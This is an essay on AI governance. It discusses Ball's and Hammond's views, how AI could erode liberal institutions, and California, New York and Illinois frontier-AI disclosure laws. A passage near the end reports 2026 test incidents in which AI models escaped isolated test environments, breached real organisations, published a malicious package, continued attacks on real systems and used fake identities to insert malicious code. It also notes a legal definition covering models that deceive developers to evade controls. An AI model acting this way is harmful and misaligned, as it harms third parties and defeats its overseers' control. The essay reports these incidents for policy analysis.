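With these figures, the comprehensive rule is worth adopting when $p$ is above 0.10, and the disclosure rule when it is above 0.03. Raising $p$ alone can move a person from a position like Cowen's to one like Hammond's, and then to support for strict regulation now. This fits Wiblin's remark that the best single predictor of a person's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find a loss of control.

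Ball no longer fits that pattern so well, because his expectations about speed have changed. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, he said a fully automated AI researcher was not especially close. By February 2026, in Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he expected each leading company's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. In the second part, he said there was a real possibility that superintelligence would follow serious automation within months or a couple of years, though he did not consider it the most likely outcome. A faster pace leaves less time for a later rule, so $p$ should rise. He still opposed comprehensive standards, because he doubted officials could write good ones.

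In the example, that doubt lowers $e$. If $p$ is 0.20 and the comprehensive rule would prevent only a twentieth of the harm, its expected benefit falls from 40 to 10, below its cost of 20, while the disclosure rule still passes easily. Someone can therefore expect danger soon and still reject most regulation. By 2026 Ball disagreed with people who wanted stricter rules mainly about whether government could make rules that work.

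The result also depends on how bad the lock-in would be. If a mistaken rule would concentrate power permanently, and $C$ were 500 instead of 40, the original comprehensive rule would fail even if the harm were certain to come first. At the other extreme, someone who counts human extinction as an almost infinite harm can justify nearly any rule that might help a little. That argument fails if bad standards could make AI less safe, as Ball claims, because part of the harm then also counts against the rule. A legislature can also reduce $C$ by giving a rule an expiry date. Hammond comes close to this when he recommends compute thresholds "as a temporary measure".

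### Waiting is also a choice

The formula doesn't account for how waiting can change the options. A reader of Ball's September 2025 post objected that inaction can also lock a country in. Ball had predicted that the politics of AI would become coarser and more populist. The reader argued that by the time officials know which rules are wise, it may no longer be possible to pass them.

Events in 2026 gave the objection some weight. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026), Ball complained that the Trump administration had in practice created a licensing regime for frontier models, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to satisfy it. While Congress left the question alone, officials hurriedly settled it with the kind of preapproval that Ball most wanted to avoid.

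Legislatures could reduce the conflict by writing a rule early and having it bind later. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal, warns that "delay carries its own risks", even though uncertainty makes it tempting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in May 2026 that it combines transparency, audits and whistleblower protection with "if-then" commitments (Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*). A legislature would decide in advance what evidence should trigger a duty, and companies would not have to comply until that evidence appeared. Ball's promise to reconsider once models could reason was an informal commitment of the same kind, and a law with such a trigger might have avoided the year's delay between o1 and SB 53. The legislature would still have to choose the right trigger, and SB 1047's trigger, a compute threshold, went out of date within months.

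## How could AI break the institutions that protect liberty?

Anyone who plans to regulate AI later assumes that a working government will still exist to do it. Samuel Hammond questioned that assumption in *AI and Leviathan*, a series of three essays published on the Foundation for American Innovation's website in August and September 2023. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.) Hammond thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on AI's direct effects and too little on how societies will change in response. He writes in the second essay that "internet safety" meant identity theft, cybercrime and child exploitation in the early 2000s, but the internet's effects on politics and culture turned out to matter far more. He expects AI to have similar effects on a larger scale.

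### The x-ray glasses

Hammond asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and even work on old photographs. A wearer might notice a friend's cancer early. But privacy and security would collapse overnight, because people had designed their homes, clothes and locks for eyes that see only visible light. He thinks society could respond in three ways:

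- People could change their culture, accepting nudity and giving up the expectation of privacy.
- They could adapt physically, with lead underwear and impenetrable walls.
- The state could ban or restrict the glasses, inspect people's eyewear and punish violators.

A voluntary agreement not to wear the glasses would not last. Hammond calls this a prisoner's dilemma: each person does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all of them kept it. Someone who gives up the glasses loses their benefits, while the neighbours can still see through the walls. So everyone ends up wearing them, including people who would have preferred a world without them. The argument depends on the glasses being almost undetectable, which Hammond mentions only briefly. If neighbours could see who was cheating, social pressure might lead many people to keep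 the agreement.

Hammond says the glasses are almost literal. Researchers can already work out the position of bodies in a room from how they disturb Wi-Fi signals, and AI can identify people by their gait or recover what someone types from the sound of the keys. He thinks that even if app stores refuse to carry the worst applications, it will make little difference once the technology is cheap and open source. Instead of pausing AI, he wants to speed up defensive technology so that adaptation becomes easier than enforcement.

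### How a few attackers bring surveillance on everyone

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but argues that it could still change life for everyone. He draws on what the risk writer Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule. For example, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, but many shared spaces ban peanuts to be safe.

His main example is airport security. Before September 2001, it was almost invisible, and people could drive between Canada and the United States without a passport. Then 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe during a flight. The United States tightened security at its airports and borders, passed the Patriot Act and paid for new kinds of surveillance, and the public got used to it.

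Hammond thinks the country overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear later subsided, but the government kept the security measures, added to them and used some against domestic threats. This supports his claim that surveillance is easier to introduce than to remove. It also suggests that the amount of surveillance depends on politics as well as technology, since a government that had judged the danger more accurately might have done less.

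If AI creates security and privacy risks everywhere, Hammond expects more shops and public parks to operate like airports. Shops and parks rely on the goodwill of the people in them, while airports are unusually easy to control because they are enclosed and anyone who objects to a search can travel another way. AI could make the checks less annoying by comparing faces with a database as people walk in. But it could also draw on their expressions, body language and social media posts, so each person would give up far more information than at a metal detector.

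### Monitoring costs and the size of the state

Hammond draws on the economist Ronald Coase to explain why this would change institutions as well as daily life. Coase argued that companies exist, even though people could make contracts with one another instead, because of transaction costs. These are the time and money spent finding a partner, bargaining and checking that the other side has done what it promised. Companies hire employees when outside contractors are too hard to monitor. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. Neighbours could trade rights to clean air with a factory, but so many people would have to negotiate that taxing the factory is easier.

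The basic idea fits in one line, although Hammond does not write it this way. An organisation does a job itself when

$$A < T$$

where $A$ is the cost of supervising its own staff and $T$ is the cost of contracting with outsiders and checking their work. A technology that lowers only $A$ should make organisations larger, and one that lowers only $T$ should favour contracts and markets. AI could lower both, so the theory doesn't predict by itself whether states will grow or shrink.

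The best evidence Hammond cites comes from the nineteenth-century United States. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, used the personnel records of federal employees from 1817 to 1905 to find where the government had staff. They also calculated the travel time between Washington and each county for every decade from 1820 to 1900, as the railways spread. Shorter journeys made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials.

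Railways also bring trade, and a richer county may attract more officials however long the journey to the capital. The two economists therefore compared counties that had gained similar amounts of local track and similar access to markets, but whose journeys to Washington had shortened by different amounts. They also tested travel times to other large cities and found that these had no effect on the federal presence.

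They estimate that if travel times to Washington had stayed the same, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points (about a quarter) lower by 1900. The effect was particularly strong in jobs that are hard to supervise, and tax bureaus accounted for much of it. As journeys shortened, officials also kept their jobs longer and fewer colleagues in the same office shared a surname, which suggests that Washington relied less on patronage and family ties.

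Mastrorocco and Teso accept that easier communication might also have worked by letting managers in the capital solve problems that local staff couldn't. They note strong evidence that war drives the growth of states. But their results make it hard to dismiss monitoring costs as a cause.

Hammond cited an earlier version of the study, which also used the spread of the telegraph, and concluded that AI would soon let bureaucracies see what had been hidden from them. He left open whether they would grow as a result. AI might let regulators write extremely detailed rules for things they could never see before, or it might automate compliance so thoroughly that agencies need far fewer people and buildings.

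Hammond was more confident that the most extreme monitoring would move into private hands. If AI made lie detectors almost perfectly reliable, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American defendant from having to take the test. A law also stops employers from demanding one, but it would be impossible to enforce if they could run the test on a secret recording of an employee's face. Hammond argued that liberal constitutions have never really prevented invasive surveillance, and have mostly handed it to competing private organisations. Since companies also adopt AI faster than governments, he expected liberal governments to become weaker relative to the rest of society.

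### The narrow corridor and its two exits

Hammond takes the phrase "narrow corridor" from a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They call a state that dominates its society a Despotic Leviathan, and one too weak to keep order or protect rights an Absent Leviathan. Liberty survives in the corridor between the two, where the state is strong and society is strong enough to restrain it.

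Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, which both have mountains, strong local loyalties and a central government with limited power. Swiss institutions hold the country together anyway, whereas Afghanistan's weak state left a demand for order that the Taliban could meet. He also argues that modern individual rights developed alongside centralised states with effective courts and tax collection. If that is right, weakening the state doesn't automatically make people freer.

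The corridor runs diagonally across a graph of society's power against the state's. A country can stay inside it while both powers grow, provided neither gets too far ahead. In *The Narrow Path*, a later Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, Hammond said AI strengthens both at once. Security agencies can collect and analyse more data, while ordinary people gain something like the abilities of a CIA agent, so liberty depends on which side gains faster.

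*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how researchers might track this. It scores the power of state and society in different countries over time. In its results, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave the corridor towards state dominance, while Britain and the United States stay inside. The Democratic Republic of Congo scores only about 3.2 on both measures. The results closely match the book's classifications, but a language model may well have learned those from the book or its reviews.

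AI could push a democracy out of the corridor in either direction. In the first essay, Hammond calls one outcome an "AI Leviathan", a single global power that restores order with Chinese-style surveillance and social credit scores. In the other, the state collapses, and new organisations built around AI provide security and settle disputes in small territories. He thinks the second danger can lead to the first, because a government that sees AI as a threat to its sovereignty will be tempted to impose totalitarian controls. Hammond went further in his ninety-five theses, writing that an intelligence explosion would probably cause state collapse or regime change even in the best case.

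Some people in Hammond's tradition might welcome a much weaker state. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), an essay on the Foundation's website, a self-described classical liberal calls the state a "tragic necessity" and is intrigued by the possibility that AI could one day perform enough of its core functions to allow a new kind of civilisation. Hammond was an anarchist in his teens and understands the attraction. He gave up anarchism because he concluded that small competing jurisdictions would constantly face pressure to merge or the threat of conquest, and would end up rebuilding centralised states. In the podcast interview, he said that "some kind of surveillance state" was probably inevitable, and that the important question was who would govern it and within what limits.

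### The default timeline to 2045

In the third essay, Hammond imagines what happens if the American government hardly changes. He calls the essay informed speculation to help with planning. He starts by assuming that AI will destabilise society at least as much as the printing press did.

| Period | Hammond's default scenario |
|---|---|
| 2024–27 | Synthetic content fills the internet, companies automate office work, and AI malware spreads |
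| 2028–31 | AI matches people on most tasks by about 2029, knowledge workers lose jobs, and Washington starts to regulate frontier companies |
| 2032–35 | Agencies lose track of the economy, while private arbitration and product certification grow |
| 2036–39 | General-purpose robots arrive, and people abandon public schools and other local services |
| 2040–45 | Cities turn into guarded company towns, and strong states conquer failed ones |

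In the scenario, private companies take over one public function after another because they offer better service. Hammond's precedent is Uber. In about five years, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from roughly 90 percent to 10 percent. He thinks control of the market passed from a public commission to companies that use customer ratings to keep drivers honest. He expects something similar in health care, product safety and the courts.

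Public agencies face more work than they can handle. AI accountants make everyone's taxes more complicated, and the audit rate collapses. AI-assisted lawsuits flood the courts, so businesses turn to private AI judges that can read enormous amounts of evidence in an afternoon. Developers submit new drugs faster than the Food and Drug Administration can review them, and patients turn to grey markets. The government could use AI too, but union protests, procurement rules, judicial review and the Senate filibuster hold up the necessary reforms.

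In Hammond's scenario, neighbourhoods have their own drones and face-recognition cameras by the late 2030s. In the 2040s many cities become company towns, where checkpoints scan vehicles for contraband and machines test the sewage for engineered germs. Few people without private security leave the cities, except to travel between secure zones. Countries now fall into three groups: police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with the kind of electronic government he had admired in Estonia. America would be a failed state without its scattered small jurisdictions, some of which do well.

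Shortly before 2045, engineers in one of these free cities, in Solano County, California, finish training a system that may be superintelligent. They know the danger but badly want to switch it on, and nobody is left with the power to stop them. Hammond concludes that the order of AI risks matters, because even if the earlier stages of AI kill nobody, they may destroy the institutions people will need at a more dangerous stage.

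Hammond promised a fourth part about a better outcome, in which political leaders reform institutions quickly enough to create what he called a constrained AI Leviathan. That part doesn't seem to have appeared. TechFreedom's *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode about the essays, links only to the first three.

### What had happened by late 2026

Several of the early forecasts are hard to score. Hammond predicted that most online content would be synthetic within a few years, but whether he was right depends on what counts as content, and nobody can reliably identify all synthetic content. He also predicted that Hollywood would be among the first industries to fight AI, but its writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he published the essay.

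His most specific forecast for 2024 to 2027 was that several "weakly agentic" AIs (systems with a limited ability to act on their own) would leak onto the internet and infect computers. He thought this would remind experts of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

Something fairly close to this happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had hacked another company. Just over a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment and accessed the systems of three real organisations, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, one model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. Another model reached a database and continued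 its attack after recognising that the system was real.

Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* records that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

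Hammond correctly predicted that AI agents would attack outside computers without anyone intending it, and roughly when. But these agents were working on security tests that their developers or a government had set up, and no self-copying program spread across the internet as the Morris worm did. The incidents also had not set off the worldwide rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications that he expected.

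Parts of his forecast for 2028 to 2031 came true early. He expected the best-paid jobs of the early 2030s to involve directing large teams of AIs, and by late 2026 he was writing that frontier models already worked in large teams for weeks at a time. He also expected the White House and Congress to have taken steps to regulate frontier companies by 2031. The White House was restricting models by mid-2026, but Congress had not yet passed a law.

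In the same forecast, Hammond predicted that alignment would get easier as models grew, and that the biggest would be "eminently controllable". The incidents of July 2026 make this look doubtful, though they don't settle the matter. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so such behaviour was very rare there. One of its models also stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Such behaviour was much more common in the British tests, where the institute had switched off some safeguards, left internet access open and sometimes set tasks that appeared impossible by legitimate means. Still, developers learned about some of these attacks only months afterwards, which would not have happened if they could control their models easily.

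### What the 2025 paper adds

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) covers some of the missing fourth part in a more academic form. Justin Bullock studies public administration, and Séb Krier works at Google DeepMind. Bullock's summary for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, compares liberal democracy to a highwire act and each big new technology to a gust of wind.

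The paper keeps the two exits from Hammond's essays and looks more closely at how AI could change government from the inside, starting with individual decisions. American tax authorities audit many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because crude software can check their simple returns. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI official for a bad decision, and many agencies using the same model may all make the same mistake.

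AI could also change how government agencies are organised. Scholars of administration use the term "system-level bureaucracy" for an organisation in which software makes most decisions and few officials deal with the public directly. Bullock and his co-authors expect AGI to make such organisations more common. This could make government faster and more predictable, but it would also let a few people at the top direct everything. A government that needs thousands of officials has to worry that they might refuse an illegal order, and it would have less reason to worry if obedient software did their work.

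Finally, AI could change how citizens tell government what they want. The paper discusses "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express each person's views on far more questions than that person has time to study. The twins might give voters more influence over policy. But whoever controlled the twins could manipulate them, and people who leave politics to software may lose some of the dignity of taking part.

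Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between uses of AI that make society easier for the state to monitor and uses that make it harder. AI makes society more "legible" to officials, in the political scientist James Scott's sense that they can more easily see and measure what people do. But it also helps people hide behind synthetic identities and complicated financial structures, and billions of AI agents may produce more activity than anyone can follow.

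If the state wins, the result may be the perfect enforcement that Hammond warned about in his theses. For example, in 2022 the American road-safety regulator made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which human drivers regularly do and mostly get away with. The paper argues that such strict enforcement has one advantage, because it exposes bad laws and may push legislators to change them.

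To stay in the corridor, the paper recommends privacy technology that can analyse encrypted data without revealing it, research into how AI models reach their decisions, and agencies that combine AI with human judgement. It also recommends that governments rehearse possible futures. These proposals are sensible, but some of them conflict. Strong privacy tools protect people from a despotic state but also help criminals escape a weak one. The paper recognises this and suggests legal procedures for breaking privacy in defined circumstances, but it doesn't explain how a government can tell whether despotism or weakness is the closer danger.

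### Does cheaper monitoring enlarge the state or shrink it?

Hammond argues that cheaper monitoring explains the growth of the federal government in the nineteenth century, and predicts that it will lead private organisations to displace that government in the twenty-first. Both could be true, but cheaper monitoring alone is not enough to predict whether government will grow or be displaced.

Part of the difficulty is that he combines two kinds of monitoring. Mastrorocco and Teso studied how well politicians could supervise their own officials, while the x-ray glasses are about watching everyone else. A government might use AI to supervise its tax inspectors without learning anything more about taxpayers, or to learn more about taxpayers without supervising its inspectors any better. The railway study supports the claim that better supervision of officials lets a state expand, but it doesn't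 show what happens when everyone can watch everyone.

The two economists also point to research showing that companies grow when their owners can monitor them more easily. So states and companies can both expand at the expense of smaller, more personal organisations. Companies would displace governments only if they benefited more than governments did, and so gained share relative to them.

Hammond argues that AI could break the institutions that protect liberty because companies adopt it faster than governments do and constitutions restrict what governments may do with it. The 2025 paper makes the first point explicitly, predicting an absent Leviathan if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than in government. It also cites a study that shows why governments can lag. A tax department's AI model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not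 exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results.

These explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by following the same public function in several countries:

| If the main cause is | Then researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Cheaper monitoring alone | Governments take on more work wherever they use AI |
| Slow adoption by government | Early adopters such as Estonia keep their functions, while slower governments lose them to companies |
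| Constitutional limits | Monitoring moves to private bodies in liberal countries even if their governments adopt AI quickly |

Useful measures would include the share of tax returns that officials audit, the length of court delays, the share of disputes that go to private arbitration, and spending on private security relative to police. Data on who owns surveillance cameras would not be enough, because private surveillance strengthens the state if the police can buy or demand the recordings. Hammond mentions data brokers as an example of private monitoring, but governments can buy from them too.

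Hammond's own examples fit the prediction of a shrinking state less well than he suggests. In the third essay, he uses airports to show the advantages of leaving security to private organisations. But private contractors screened passengers at American airports before the attacks of 2001, and Congress then gave the job to a new federal agency. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission survived the arrival of Uber and licenses its drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles. A frightened public wanted the state to take charge of airport security, and the state caught up with ride-hailing after a few years. Hammond assumes in his default scenario that neither kind of response happens on a large enough scale to save the government.

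### Do states need their citizens?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that liberal institutions could fail even without monitoring. States have historically needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. That need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. If AI can do the work and the fighting, a state could still hold elections but have much less reason to heed the results.

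This would push a country towards despotism even if it never built a surveillance system. Hammond's preferred remedy, a government that uses AI well, could therefore make the problem worse by reducing the government's dependence on people. Bullock and his co-authors nearly make this point when they cite research on manufacturing jobs, which found that large industrial workforces favoured democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. But they don't ask what happens to that bargaining power when machines do the work.

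But despotism may be less stable than it looks. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that authoritarian governments often depend on economic growth for their legitimacy. AI could raise output while making many workers less valuable, and a regime can't solve that problem by coercing software. Hammond is less optimistic because he thinks China learned from the Arab Spring and, since it controls its networks, is already well prepared for powerful AI.

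### The printing press, attack and defence

Hammond relies heavily on a comparison with the printing press. The press was about two centuries old when the English Civil War began, but he argues that the war came just as printed output began to rise sharply. Dissenters could suddenly find people who agreed with them, and everyone became more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. He dates the near-collapse of censorship to 1643, when radical groups gained a largely unregulated market for their ideas.

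But the fighting had started in 1642, so by Hammond's own dates the collapse of censorship can't have caused the war, even if it made the conflict more radical. The two centuries between the invention of printing and its supposed effect also leave plenty of room for other causes. He calls the war's immediate causes complex and says Parliament was already contesting the Crown's authority. Printing did matter, but it helped states as well as rebels. According to the 2025 paper, it made better administrative records possible, which let governments centralise and later gave people a state worth restraining. The comparison is good evidence that information technology can change political institutions, but poor evidence about which way AI will change them, or how fast.

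The walled-city scenario also assumes that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in open places. In the first essay, Hammond treated this as uncertain and wrote that a good balance between attack and defense could make security invisible again. By the third essay, people outside the guarded cities are at the mercy of militias and drug cartels.

The incidents of 2026 support both possibilities. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, which suggests that ordinary defences are weak. In the British tests, careful reviewers stopped the most serious attempt, although the institute admitted that several attacks had come close to succeeding. AI that finds security flaws can also help defenders fix them, and a software company can send a fix to millions of computers at once. Nobody can retrofit every home against x-ray glasses or protect every city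 from a new disease that quickly. Attackers may therefore keep an advantage in biology and physical privacy for longer than in software.

Hammond's conclusion about the order of risks also depends on timing. In his scenario, about 15 years pass between AI that matches people on most tasks and the first attempt at superintelligence, because shortages of data and computing power slow progress. That gives institutions time to decay, but also to reform. Dean Ball's February 2026 forecast allowed for a much shorter gap. If the gap is that short, the government that has to deal with superintelligence will be much like today's, with the same agencies and procurement rules and very little time to change them.

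## What should frontier developers have to disclose, and is disclosure enough?

A government with little time to change can at least find out what AI companies are building. Hammond and Ball both want the leading developers to disclose it. Ball worked out his version in 2024, after opposing a stricter bill in California.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 early in 2024 and amended it heavily before it passed. Ball's criticism of an early draft, which Cowen published as Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, is mostly about the guarantees it required from developers. They would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability", whether it acted alone or at someone's request. Ball thought this was very hard to promise about a general-purpose tool. He wrote that using GPT-4 to write a phishing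 email against a city's wastewater plant might well count as a hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had been required to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers to commit serious crimes.

He also thought the bill could make it nearly impossible to release frontier models as open source, because it pushed developers to monitor users and be able to cut them off. A developer can't do that once people have downloaded a model to their own machines.

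The final version was milder. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required developers to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer failed to comply and such harm followed. An amendment also limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it was unlikely to cover two founders in a garage. Ball's comparison with Apple is therefore a good objection only to the early draft. His point about general-purpose tools still partly applies, because a court would have had to decide what reasonable care means for a product with countless uses.

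Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. Ball shared the first complaint. The second leads towards regulating uses of AI, which Ball likes even less than regulating models.

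### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

Within weeks of the veto, Ball published a joint proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI who disagreed with him about SB 1047. It appeared first in *TIME* and then on the website of Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They noted that a few companies did most of the leading research and rarely published it any more, so the public didn't know what the companies were making and couldn't deliberate about AI policy. They thought a lab might even build a world-changing system more or less in secret, and called the resulting imbalance of power inconsistent with a republican form of government.

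They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- A lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, as its own safety plan defines one. It would not have to explain how it got there. It could report through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could keep the lab's name secret.
- A lab would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. OpenAI already published such a document, which it called a model spec, and Anthropic called its version a constitution.
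- A lab would publish its safety cases, which are its arguments that a model will pursue the intended goals or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It could redact trade secrets. Outsiders could criticise a safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it.
- The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. Here the authors wanted to start from SB 1047, whose whistleblower provisions they thought had ended up "reasonably close to the ideal".

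The capability reports are the boldest part, because they would cover models that a company has not released and may never release. The published goals are more practical because they let users tell intended behaviour from faults, which researchers can then collect and study.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office described their final report, published in June 2025, as promoting a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. The Chamber of Progress (a technology lobby group) and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill at one stage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect the following January.

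The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

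The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it stops people stealing unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

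The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles, and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

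Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Stolen or altered weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, with a catastrophe defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

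The whistleblower provisions are also narrow. They protect employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds something alarming must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees get fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

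Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large category. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records other changes that weakened the bill, including an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a narrower definition that counts some categories of incident only if they actually cause harm.

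Ball supported SB 53, although it gives the public less information than he and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. It doesn't require companies to publish the goals they train their models to follow, and what the state learns about unreleased models stays confidential. The summaries of risk assessments it requires are also weaker than safety cases, because a company can list the tests it ran without arguing that they show the model is safe.

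### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Besides disclosure, that version required developers to have appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after securing a promise of amendments. She complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept several of the original provisions.

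The definitions and most of the duties in New York's RAISE Act now match California's, but New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

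| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Large developer | Trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations; revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
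| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, it can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, which gives a company less reason to postpone a firm conclusion.

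Market liberals have been most favorable to the California law. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law's limited scope and adds that its value will depend on how the state carries it out and whether the state keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes on AI, opposed the original RAISE Act. He thought its penalties might be too small for big companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked the resources to enforce it well, that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, and that there might be too few auditors to check compliance. Hochul's memorandum made much the same complaint about vague duties, and the final text dropped most of what Frazier had found vague.

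The Illinois law comes closest to Ball's 2025 proposal for private auditors, although the auditors don't need state approval. Ball was due to start as OpenAI's head of strategic futures on the day Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The law covers OpenAI, so anything he says about it from then on comes from an interested party.

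### Models or companies?

All three states use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Hammond defended compute thresholds in his ninety-five theses as a temporary measure, which fits his preference for a light rule that applies to only a few labs. A threshold is easy to state, developers know in advance whether a model will exceed it, and a high one exempts almost all developers.

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan think the law should cover large AI companies instead of particular models, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is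 more like banking. Their sample text covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI.

Their main complaint about thresholds is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 got better answers by using more computation while it worked on a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Alongside it, OpenAI released a much smaller model, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

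Better training methods cause the same problem. Suppose a model needs $C_0 = 10^{27}$ operations today to reach some dangerous level of skill, and that better methods cut the requirement to a quarter each year, which is roughly the pace Ball assumed in 2025. After $t$ years a developer needs

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{4^t}$$

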